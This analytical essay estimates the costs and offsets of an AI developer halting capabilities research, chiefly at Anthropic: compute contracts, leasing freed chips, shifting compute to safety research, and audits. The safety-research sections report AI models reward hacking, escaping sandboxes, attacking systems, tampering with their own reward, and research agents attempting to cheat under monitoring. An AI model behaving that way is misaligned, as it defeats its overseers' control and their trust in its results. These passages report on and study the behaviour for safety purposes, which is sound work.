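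A complete stop on capabilities research might free around two-thirds of Anthropic's compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill. (Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of research computing, but that exceeds Anthropic's whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.) Most of the rest of the bill went to research, and safety work used only about 6% of research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

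That is close to the starting point of Larsen and Dean's example of moving compute from capabilities research to other uses. Their figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
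| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding.) Only some of the compute freed from capabilities research goes to serving customers, partly because more traffic needs more screening. In this example, the developer uses about one chip for screening for every five that serve customers. The idle share stays the same because a developer always has some machines on standby, some out of order and some new ones it hasn't started using.

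To use the freed compute for serving customers, the developer in the example would need demand to reach 2.7 times its previous level. If demand grew by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter of 2026, that would take nearly eight months. Most of the income from this growth would be continuing income, because the developer would have served that demand with capacity it already planned to add.

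### Why the bill continues

Anthropic rents most of its compute, much of it on take-or-pay terms, which require a customer to pay for capacity even if the customer doesn't use it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimums Anthropic has promised the three largest cloud companies.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
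| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. It can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. A decision to stop training would not release it from any of the three agreements.

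Press totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because Anthropic left the total blank in its October prospectus and journalists added up different sets of contracts. Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with leases of chips. Forlini (2026) gives a total of up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts for services and equipment, and 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, in which the $750 billion included up to $150 billion of deals still in negotiation.

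Anthropic then gave its own figure in an amendment of 2 November, reporting about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It raised this to $900.9 billion in another amendment eight days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

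This is the most complete total, but it is a poor measure of what Anthropic must pay if it uses none of the compute. Zinner warns against adding the contracts together for that purpose, because some set fixed minimums, some let either side cancel, and others depend on what the supplier delivers. Anthropic also leaves out of the total $125–150 billion that it expects to pay for more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

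The bills that fall due during a halt matter more to a developer considering one. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, or about $8 billion for an average six weeks. It spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year, so it has signed up for much more capacity than it was using. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending had already been growing. A year-long halt would free far more compute by its end than at its start, and Anthropic would need buyers for all of it.

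Anthropic could afford to leave chips idle for a while. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. But a long halt could make borrowing harder. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, but Zinner reports that Google can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them.

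During a halt, Anthropic could cut its compute bill without finding new customers, by moving existing ones onto the long-term compute that training would have used and letting its short-term contracts run out. The expensive short-term compute it bought in the third quarter made up just over half of that bill. This works only if the contracts expire soon enough. A six-week halt, for example, would end before a three-month notice period did.

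### Whether customers would buy more

According to Tully, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of compute, including the compute its researchers used. In the first half of the year, it had nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent serving customers.

The $7 is an average over work that customers already wanted to pay for. The freed research chips could earn as much only if customers had more work of the same value and could not get enough of Anthropic's models to do it. If the chips did earn that much, stopping research would be very profitable in the short run.

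There were many signs of unmet demand in the spring of 2026. According to the consulting firm BCG, developers used to handle shortages by keeping the subscription price the same and restricting use through rate limits (caps on how much a customer may use in a given time), queues and slower service. Then they began to change the pricing. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, introduced hard weekly limits in March. In April, Anthropic began moving enterprise customers to a fee of $20 a seat plus a charge for every token, and explicitly linked the change to its shortage of compute. OpenAI started metering its coding agent, Codex, the same month, and GitHub tightened the limits on its Copilot assistant days later. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reported that limited compute could worsen service for Anthropic's customers.

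A developer can sell less extra use than its rate limits suggest. A subscriber who reaches the weekly limit wants more answers at no extra charge, and may want far fewer if they have to pay for each one. Raising the limit brings in no immediate revenue, though it may keep some subscribers from leaving. Metered customers pay for every additional request, so the freed chips are worth most if the developer has been short of capacity to serve them.

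Anthropic's third quarter is a crude test of how revenue responds to a large increase in compute. Its compute bill rose by about 77%, while its revenue rose by 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue, compared with average revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the previous quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs had reached 58% of revenue.

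Expensive new compute and Anthropic's price cuts lowered the $1.25, as did research, which probably used some of that compute. If weaker models were the main cause of the slowdown, as Mowshowitz thinks, a halted developer may also find that buyers lose interest just as it acquires the chips to serve them.

### Why the next chip-hour earns less

A developer whose customers already buy all they want at the current price has to offer a lower price to sell more. If it cuts the price for everyone, it also loses money on what it was already selling. Let *p* be the price and *e* the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The revenue gained by selling one more unit is then

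*p*(1 − 1/*e*).

If the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is 2, selling one more unit adds half its price to revenue. If *e* is 1, it adds nothing, and below 1 the developer's revenue falls as it sells more. The comparison of OpenRouter models in *State of AI* implies an elasticity of only about 0.05 to 0.07. Even if that understates the response to a price cut, the true value would have to be more than ten times as large for a general price cut to raise revenue.

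The developer could fill idle chips by charging less for work that can wait, without lowering its price for urgent work. BCG gives the example of an overnight job that summarises a batch of documents, which is worth less to the buyer than an agent answering customers at nine in the morning. The developer would need to limit the discount to work it would not otherwise get.

Freed chips are also worth less because demand varies through the week. Pretraining uses chips day and night, while office workers send most of their requests during working hours. If customers needed the extra capacity ten hours a day, five days a week, they would use less than a third of the hours that a halt frees. The developer would have to sell the rest cheaply or leave them unused.

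Many of the chips may also be of the wrong type or in the wrong place. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and engineers have to adapt software to each. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held Trainium chips for Anthropic with the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. A German company that has to keep its data in Europe could not use them. BCG also notes that a chip in Virginia can't replace an identical one in Frankfurt when the work has to run near the data.

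A newly freed group of chips also earns little until enough customers share it. To produce a token, the chips read the model's weights from their memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so a single copy needs at least 13 chips, plus room for each customer's conversation. One pass through the weights can produce the next token for many customers at once, so a group of chips with five customers costs almost as much to run as one with fifty.

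A pretraining cluster also has very fast connections among thousands of chips, because the chips must continually combine their adjustments to the weights during training. Serving a model requires such connections only within much smaller groups of chips. The developer has therefore paid for a network that its customers hardly use and won't pay extra for.

All of this assumes one developer halts alone. If a rule such as the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for customers applied to every American developer, they would all be trying to find customers for their freed chips at the same time. Each would have to cut prices to compete, and much of the benefit would go to customers.

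### The Colossus 1 lease

A developer could instead rent its chips out. The best precedent is a deal that SpaceX and Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026, in which Anthropic would take the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 is the older of two large data centres there that SpaceX gained when it absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Aesop Academy (2026) puts the site at roughly 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, and Epoch AI puts its computing power at about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

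SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later, when it filed its share prospectus. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into use. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX would receive the full amount only if neither did. It could count on about three months of payments at any time, or less than $4 billion.

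SpaceX was continuing its own AI work. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 was a little under half of its compute. xAI planned to expand its newer site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX could thus collect rent on older chips while it built a larger site for its own models.

The rent was high. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month comes to about $5.70 an hour for each of 300,000 H100-equivalents, compared with a market rate of $2.64 for an H100 in April. The $5.70 is an upper limit, because Epoch AI believes the fee also covered part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. Anthropic was short of compute, and few other providers could have offered so much at once.

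Leaving a data centre idle saves its owner little compared with the rent it could earn. At an assumed electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour, switching off a 300-megawatt site for six weeks would save about $18 million, while six weeks' rent at the full price of the SpaceX lease is about $1.7 billion. The owner has already bought the chips, and they lose value as newer ones come out, whether or not anyone uses them.

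The two companies later enlarged the arrangement. Zinner reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, paying about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either can again cancel with 90 days' notice, and if Anthropic did, SpaceX would have to find another tenant. Parekh reports that SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company in October, and that its AI business was the reason.

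### What a halted developer could get

The hourly rent for an H100 fell from a peak of about $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then rose to $2.64 in April 2026, according to BCG. BCG adds that published indices can show quite different prices for the same chip on the same day. Rents may have changed again since April. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell more than 30% in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue. The drop shows that investors had doubts about the business, but it doesn't show that rents had fallen.

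At $2.64 an hour, an H100 brings in about $2,660 in six weeks, and 100,000 of them bring in $266 million. Whether leasing beats serving customers depends on how many of the freed hours customers would fill. If a chip-hour earns rent *r* when leased, or revenue *v* when a customer uses it, and customers would use a share *q* of the hours, leasing is better when

*r* > *qv*.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it cost to serve its customers. If a chip-hour costs Anthropic about as much as the market rent, *v* is nearly seven times *r*, and serving customers earns more than leasing as long as they fill more than about 15% of the freed hours. If the developer has to sell the extra work at half price, customers must fill about 30%. The actual thresholds are higher because new customers bring other costs, including the cloud companies' share of sales. Still,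 a developer with customers waiting should serve them first and consider leasing only the chips they would leave idle.

Anthropic would also find it harder to lease out chips than SpaceX did, because most of the chips Anthropic uses belong to someone else. BCG notes that a company that has reserved too much capacity can do little to recover the money except sell the capacity back to the original supplier. SF Compute runs a marketplace for chip clusters that allows resale, but such marketplaces are new. A tenant would also need software that runs on the chips, which rules out many companies if the chips are Trainium.

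Anthropic might be able to sell capacity back to Amazon or Google, which could probably find another customer for the chips. BCG reports that only 1% of data centre space is vacant, and that customers have claimed about 92% of new capacity before it is built. But the suppliers would have little reason to offer a good price, since Anthropic has to pay the minimum anyway.

A six-week lease also loses time to setup, because the tenant has to move its data, adapt its software, and fix faults before it can do useful work. If setup takes two weeks, the tenant gets only four weeks of use and will pay correspondingly less. SpaceX could offer Colossus 1 for three years, but a developer that plans to resume training in January needs its chips back by then.

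The amount of compute on offer also affects the rent. Epoch AI puts the world's working AI compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic had one million or more. If Anthropic alone stopped all capabilities research and leased out two-thirds of its compute, it would add about 4% of the world's total to the rental market. The five developers with the most compute together had somewhat less than half of the total. If all five did the same, nearly a third of the world's AI compute could enter the rental market at once, and rents would probably collapse.

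### A rival as the tenant

Few companies can use 100,000 connected chips at short notice, and most of them are AI developers. A halted developer that leased its training cluster to a competitor could fund its halt with the rent, but later lose customers when the competitor released a better model trained on those chips. For anyone who wants the halt for safety reasons, this is worse still, because another company would be training on the same chips.

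SpaceX accepted the risk of helping a rival when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with xAI's Grok. How much such a lease helps the rival depends on what else it could have rented. When hardly any data center space is vacant, that may be very little, so the lease makes a real difference. If the rivals have halted too, they can't use the chips for training, but they also have no reason to pay a premium for them. A developer that halts alone would therefore get the highest rent from rivals that are still training, the tenants it has the most reason to avoid.

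The developer could also lease compute to customers outside frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that such users had more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They probably used it for purposes such as recommending videos, running open-weight models, and research in biology and robotics. Many of them would want smaller amounts, and the developer would have to find and manage a large number of customers.

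The developer could also offer a lease that forbids training. It would need a way to check compliance, since the same chips can train a model or serve one. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose could help, because they rest on a log of every job's type, user, kind of chip and chip-hours. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. But the tenant would have to open its records to an auditor, and a competitor is unlikely to agree to that just to get a lease unless the law requires it of everyone.

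A halted developer could also use leasing to evade the halt, by renting its chips to a friendly company that would run the forbidden experiments and hand over the results. Larsen and Dean count the use of outside compute among the evasions that worry them most, and want developers to state explicitly in their reports that they are not doing it.

The developer could return the chips to the cloud company instead of choosing who leases them, but the cloud company would then decide who used them. Google, for example, trains its own frontier models and could use any chips Anthropic returned to train the next Gemini.

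## Moving compute and staff to safety research

A developer that would rather not rent the chips freed by the halt to a rival can give them to its own safety researchers. The chips will then earn almost nothing, so the benefit depends on how many the researchers can use well and what the research is worth to the developer.

### Which safety work needs chips

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, uses a lot of compute when the model is large. Researchers run the model on large amounts of text, record its internal activity, and often train a second model to find patterns in that activity.

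Researchers also train models to misbehave so they can learn what causes misbehavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model in 80 real reinforcement-learning environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several released Claude models, and none behaved as badly.

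Testing and monitoring use compute every time they run. Testers may repeat a cybersecurity evaluation thousands of times, and monitoring requires a second program to check an agent's actions while the agent works. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape from a test and alerts a person. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, then pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

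Security work needs engineers more than chips. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and retired old infrastructure. It is also replacing other companies' software components with its own code, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

More compute can also make a shortage of staff worse. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers dismissed some real faults as false alarms. Extra compute for monitoring would have given the same reviewers more flags to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bottleneck across the company. By August, interactive AI agents were working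 six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

Safety research sometimes needs a new idea more than it needs extra compute or staff. In its later assessment of the summer incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment, and calls the field "unsettled science". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These new tests probably achieved more than running the old ones ten times as often would have.

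### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI agents could do safety research themselves, a developer could use its compute for that research with fewer people. In a study published in April 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic scored the results from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, human researchers reached 23% in seven days and the agents reached 97% in five. The agents worked 800 hours in total and used $18,000 of compute.

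Anthropic then had Claude try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it, tested the result and tried again. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while those proposed by six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison favours Claude because it could make more than 150 attempts in a run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals.

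In a harder trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A safety team could run many such trials during a six-week halt.

People still need to check the results. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. The agents also mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same technique. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which any commercial model would go through.

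Research of this kind would not use many chips either. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $4.5 billion on compute in six weeks. One per cent of that would pay for 2,500 studies the size of the April one, and no safety team is likely to have that many well-posed questions ready. Experiments on full-sized models would use up the money much faster.

### How much more compute safety could use

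Anthropic gave safety 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, which is perhaps 4% of all its compute. Other figures in circulation are assumptions. Gan, for example, assumes that safety gets 5% of all compute in the model's starting case. Counting published papers doesn't help, because developers publish little of their capabilities research. Safety staffing also seems small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

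Nobody seems to have measured how much extra compute safety teams could put to good use within weeks. Longer-term proposals range from 11% of a developer's compute, in Larsen and Dean's example, to at least a third of its AI research budget, which Gan cites from a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. These proposals are judgements about how much safety research should get, and they don't show that researchers have enough good experiments ready.

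Anthropic could plausibly double safety research's share of its compute within a six-week halt. Teams could repeat existing experiments on larger models, run more tests and monitor more of the company's own agents. There is no major technical obstacle, since Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". But doubling safety's share would take only about another 4% of the company's compute, while a complete stop on capabilities research might free two-thirds. Raising safety's share to 25% would probably take months of hiring and planning, so most of the freed chips would have to go elsewhere at first.

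### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote compute to safety research in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. In December 2023 it published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, the problem that Claude worked on in 2026, but one source said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. A later New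 Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have kept the promise by giving the team 1–2% in the first year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute tripled in a year, 5% of the old total would be less than 2% of the new one. OpenAI later said it had promised the compute to AI safety, not to Superalignment in particular.

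OpenAI had not halted training, so every chip it gave to Superalignment was one it could have used to train a model or serve customers. A halted developer has less reason to refuse compute to safety researchers, at least until training resumes.

### What Anthropic's transfers have produced

Anthropic moved staff before it delayed any pretraining. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to this effort, along with some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, two or three months later.

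Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the software behind them and retested each environment. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as broken, badly configured or open to cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them. The people who had built the environments could do this work without first learning a new field.

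The effort did not prevent the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, when Claude models reached real computer systems during tests at an outside company. Anthropic says the spring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company suspects the repairs to its training environments prevented something worse. The experiment with the 80 faulty environments makes that plausible, but it cannot show how often the repaired environments would otherwise have caused harm.

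Some safety research takes longer. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, more than seven months later but nearly three months ahead of schedule.

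Anthropic began moving 100-odd employees to safety and security work in November, and it is too early for results. If this move goes as it did in the spring, those who repair systems they already know could be useful within weeks, while those who start new research may have little to show by January. The dozens who moved earlier have no return date, so they have a better chance of finishing longer projects.

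### Paying for safety and getting capability

Much safety research also makes models more capable. A training environment with a broken grader rewards the wrong behaviour, so repairing the grader makes the model less inclined to cheat and probably better at the task. A developer could honestly call the repair safety research, and a regulator would struggle to object. The developer also knows far more than the regulator about the purpose of each experiment.

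The AI Futures Project would require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to published safety research. Requiring publication would avoid the question of whether the work is safety or capabilities research. The minimum would start near 5%, because the group could accept even all of that going to capabilities in practice, and would later rise to about 25%. A developer could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

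Requiring a developer to publish its research removes the reward for cheating. Suppose a new training method costs $20 million of compute to develop. If the developer keeps it secret, its models will be better than its rivals' for a few months, which is worth $60 million. If it has to publish the method, its rivals adopt it too, and the developer only saves perhaps $10 million on its own training. Publication therefore turns a $40 million profit into a $10 million loss.

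A developer still has some temptation to develop a method that everyone will have, because the method may be worth the expense anyway. The public may be worse off in that case, since all developers, including foreign ones, would advance together.

Researchers who have to publish their work may avoid using the company's real systems in it. Anthropic's experiment on cheating was informative because it used a large model and environments from actual training runs. Under a strict publication rule, Anthropic would have had to give those environments to its competitors or use public substitutes, which might not have revealed the faults that matter. Publishing everything could also be dangerous, for instance if it included working methods for bypassing filters against biological weapons.

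The group acknowledges that having to publish would make the research less relevant, and proposes exceptions. Developers would publish all results by default, and all code except categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an outside auditor to let them withhold more. The auditor would see the full records and ensure that the developer published any advance in capabilities. Alternatively, the group suggests letting the research stay private while auditors check its purpose and estimate how much it would improve the developer's models. This would keep the work relevant but require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

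### How outsiders could check

Published research shows what a developer did with its safety compute, but not how much it used. To determine the amount, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) relies on audited disclosures of compute use, like those Larsen and Dean propose.

The auditors would compare the workloads running on the chips they can see with the developer's claims, and they would look for chips that the developer had not shown them. Without the second check, a developer could report a large safety share at one data centre and run forbidden experiments at another. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a workload is training or inference. Telling safety research from capabilities research is harder, so an audit of compute works best alongside publication of the research.

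Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI needs compute audits, including rules that never mention compute. To enforce a waiting period, for example, auditors must confirm that no hidden chips are running the new model for research. If pretraining is delayed but experiments continue, capability can jump suddenly once training resumes. A developer would reduce that jump by moving chips from experiments to safety work, and audits would also let it prove that it had moved them.

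An audit would have quickly exposed OpenAI's shortfall if the pledge had specified what the 20% was a share of and when it was due. But exposure may not be enough. Amodei has compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to bank examiners. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A halted developer that publishes audited figures voluntarily can stop publishing them when they become embarrassing.

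### What the developer gets back

Safety research can save a developer money if it ends the halt sooner. Several partial halts in 2026 ended this way. Anthropic restarted its cybersecurity evaluations once it had better sandboxes and monitoring, and most of its paused reinforcement learning once it had a suitable monitor. Some high-risk environments stayed closed pending human review, and extra chips would have done little to shorten that delay.

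Safety results have less influence on the length of the pretraining delay. The delay lasts at least six weeks, so good results can prevent an extension but can't make pretraining start sooner. Anthropic also judges its own progress and has a commercial reason to be satisfied with it.

A stricter standard could require a developer to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI before it resumes training. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing this, even with AI doing much of the work. Under that standard, doubling the developer's safety compute would not end the halt soon enough to help its finances.

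A developer can also save time by avoiding incidents. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed reward hacking during the training of Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training to remove it. The summer's incidents led to longer interruptions at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If such an incident sets training back three weeks, and extra safety work lowers the chance of one in the coming year from 40% to 20%, the expected saving is about four days. Those chances are invented, and a breach that led to lawsuits or the theft of model weights would do far more damage than the loss of training time.

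Evidence that safety work earns trust comes mostly from people with a stake in that claim. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so. This appeal to recruits matters to a company short of skilled people. He says only that customers "sometimes" respond similarly, and gives no figures. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't suggest that the company expects investors to pay extra for caution either. Mowshowitz reads it as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

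Trust from governments could be worth more, because a law that slowed every developer would remove most of what a developer loses to competitors by halting alone. After Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic may have influenced the accord, but the order of events doesn't establish that. Rivals may also act without a law. Deutscher reports that hours after Amodei announced the pretraining delay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. If they did, Anthropic stands out less for its caution, but it also loses less to competitors by delaying.

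The largest possible return from moving compute to safety research is a lower chance of catastrophe, which would never appear in a developer's accounts. Gan models an 18-month period of rapid progress that carries a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Shifting compute from customers to safety, most heavily at the start, lowers the chance to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, and nobody has measured either. If they are even roughly right, almost all of the benefit goes to people who are neither shareholders nor customers.

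## How much of the loss the offsets recover

Safety research earns a developer almost nothing, so any money to set against the cost of a halt has to come from customers, tenants, products or lower bills. With those four offsets written out, the formula for net loss becomes

net loss = forgone income − extra serving income − rent − product gains − avoided costs.

Forgone income is what the developer would have earned from better models during the delay in releasing them. Most of the costs Anthropic would avoid are for short-term compute. Its product gains are probably close to zero, because it moved the freed staff to safety and security work.

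### One late model

In the simplest case, a halt delays one model and leaves later ones on schedule. Let *R* be the revenue from the developer's existing models over a period as long as the delay. If the new model would have raised that revenue by a fraction *u*, the delay costs the developer *uR*.

The halt also frees a share *f* of the developer's compute. If each freed chip earned as much as the average chip, the freed compute would bring in *fR*. It may earn more or less than that, so let *q* be what the next unit of compute earns relative to the average. The extra income is then *fqR*, and the share of the forgone revenue that the developer recovers is

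*fqR* / *uR* = *fq* / *u*.

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $5.35 billion per six weeks. If *u* is 20%, a six-week delay costs it $1.07 billion. If *f* is 10% and *q* is 1, the freed chips bring in $0.54 billion, which is half of the loss. The compute bill can be used to check this figure. Anthropic spent about $2.6 billion on compute in an average six weeks of that quarter and had $2.08 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that rate, a tenth of the compute, which cost $260 million, brings in the same $0.54 billion.

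The remaining loss of about $0.53 billion is roughly 24% of the quarter's adjusted operating profit, based on the 19% margin Nolan reports.

No published figure determines *f*, *q* or *u*, so their values are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out the cost of support and misuse screening for extra customers, and the cut that cloud companies take of some sales. But the delayed model would also have cost money to serve, so the lost profit is somewhat smaller than the lost revenue.

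Newer sales figures change the dollar amounts but not the share of the loss recovered. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives a run rate (current sales scaled to a full year) of $81 billion. At that rate, the same delay would cost $1.9 billion and the freed chips would bring in $0.9 billion.

### When a halt breaks even

The developer breaks even when *fq* equals *u*. If *f* is 10% and *u* is 20%, *q* must be 2, which means each freed chip must earn twice the average.

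Serving customers took only about 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so a dollar of compute spent on customers earned about 3.7 times the average for all compute, including research. To break even, the freed chips would need to earn only a little over half as much as the chips already serving customers.

| Use of the freed chips | *q* | Share of loss recovered (*f* = 10%, *u* = 20%) |
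|---|---|---|
| Leaving them idle | 0 | None |
| Leasing them out for what they cost | 0.5 | 25% |
| Selling more service, at the extra revenue per extra dollar of compute seen in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Replacing expensive short-term compute | 0.7 | 35% |
| Earning the average for all compute | 1 | 50% |
| Earning as much as the chips that already serve customers | 3.7 | 185% |

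The figure for replacing short-term compute is based on the assumption that it costs 50% more than comparable long-term capacity. The capacity that Anthropic bought for $5.0 billion on short-term contracts in the third quarter would then have cost $3.3 billion on long-term ones. At long-term prices, all of the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion, and revenue was $2.07 for each of those dollars. Replacing a short-term chip with a freed one saves $1.50 for each dollar the chip would cost at long-term prices, or about 0.7 of the average revenue from the same capacity.

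A developer with paying customers waiting for capacity could earn more from the offsets than it lost in a short, narrow halt. A developer that had to find new buyers would probably recover between a quarter and a third of the loss. If its researchers took most of the idle chips for smaller experiments, leaving 2% of all compute to lease out at cost, it would recover only 5%.

The answer is just as sensitive to *u*. Anthropic's sales rate rose by about a quarter between July and the end of October 2026. That rise included ordinary adoption as well as a new model, so a *u* of 20% looks high for a routine upgrade, though it could be low for the first model from a new pretraining run. If *u* were 10%, the freed chips in the original example would cover the whole loss, and if it were 50%, they would cover a fifth of it.

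Growth also works against the developer, because the freed chips earn money now and the lost sales come later, when the company is larger. If revenue grows by a factor *g* between the halt and the date when the delayed model should have gone on sale, the recovered share becomes

*fq* / (*ug*).

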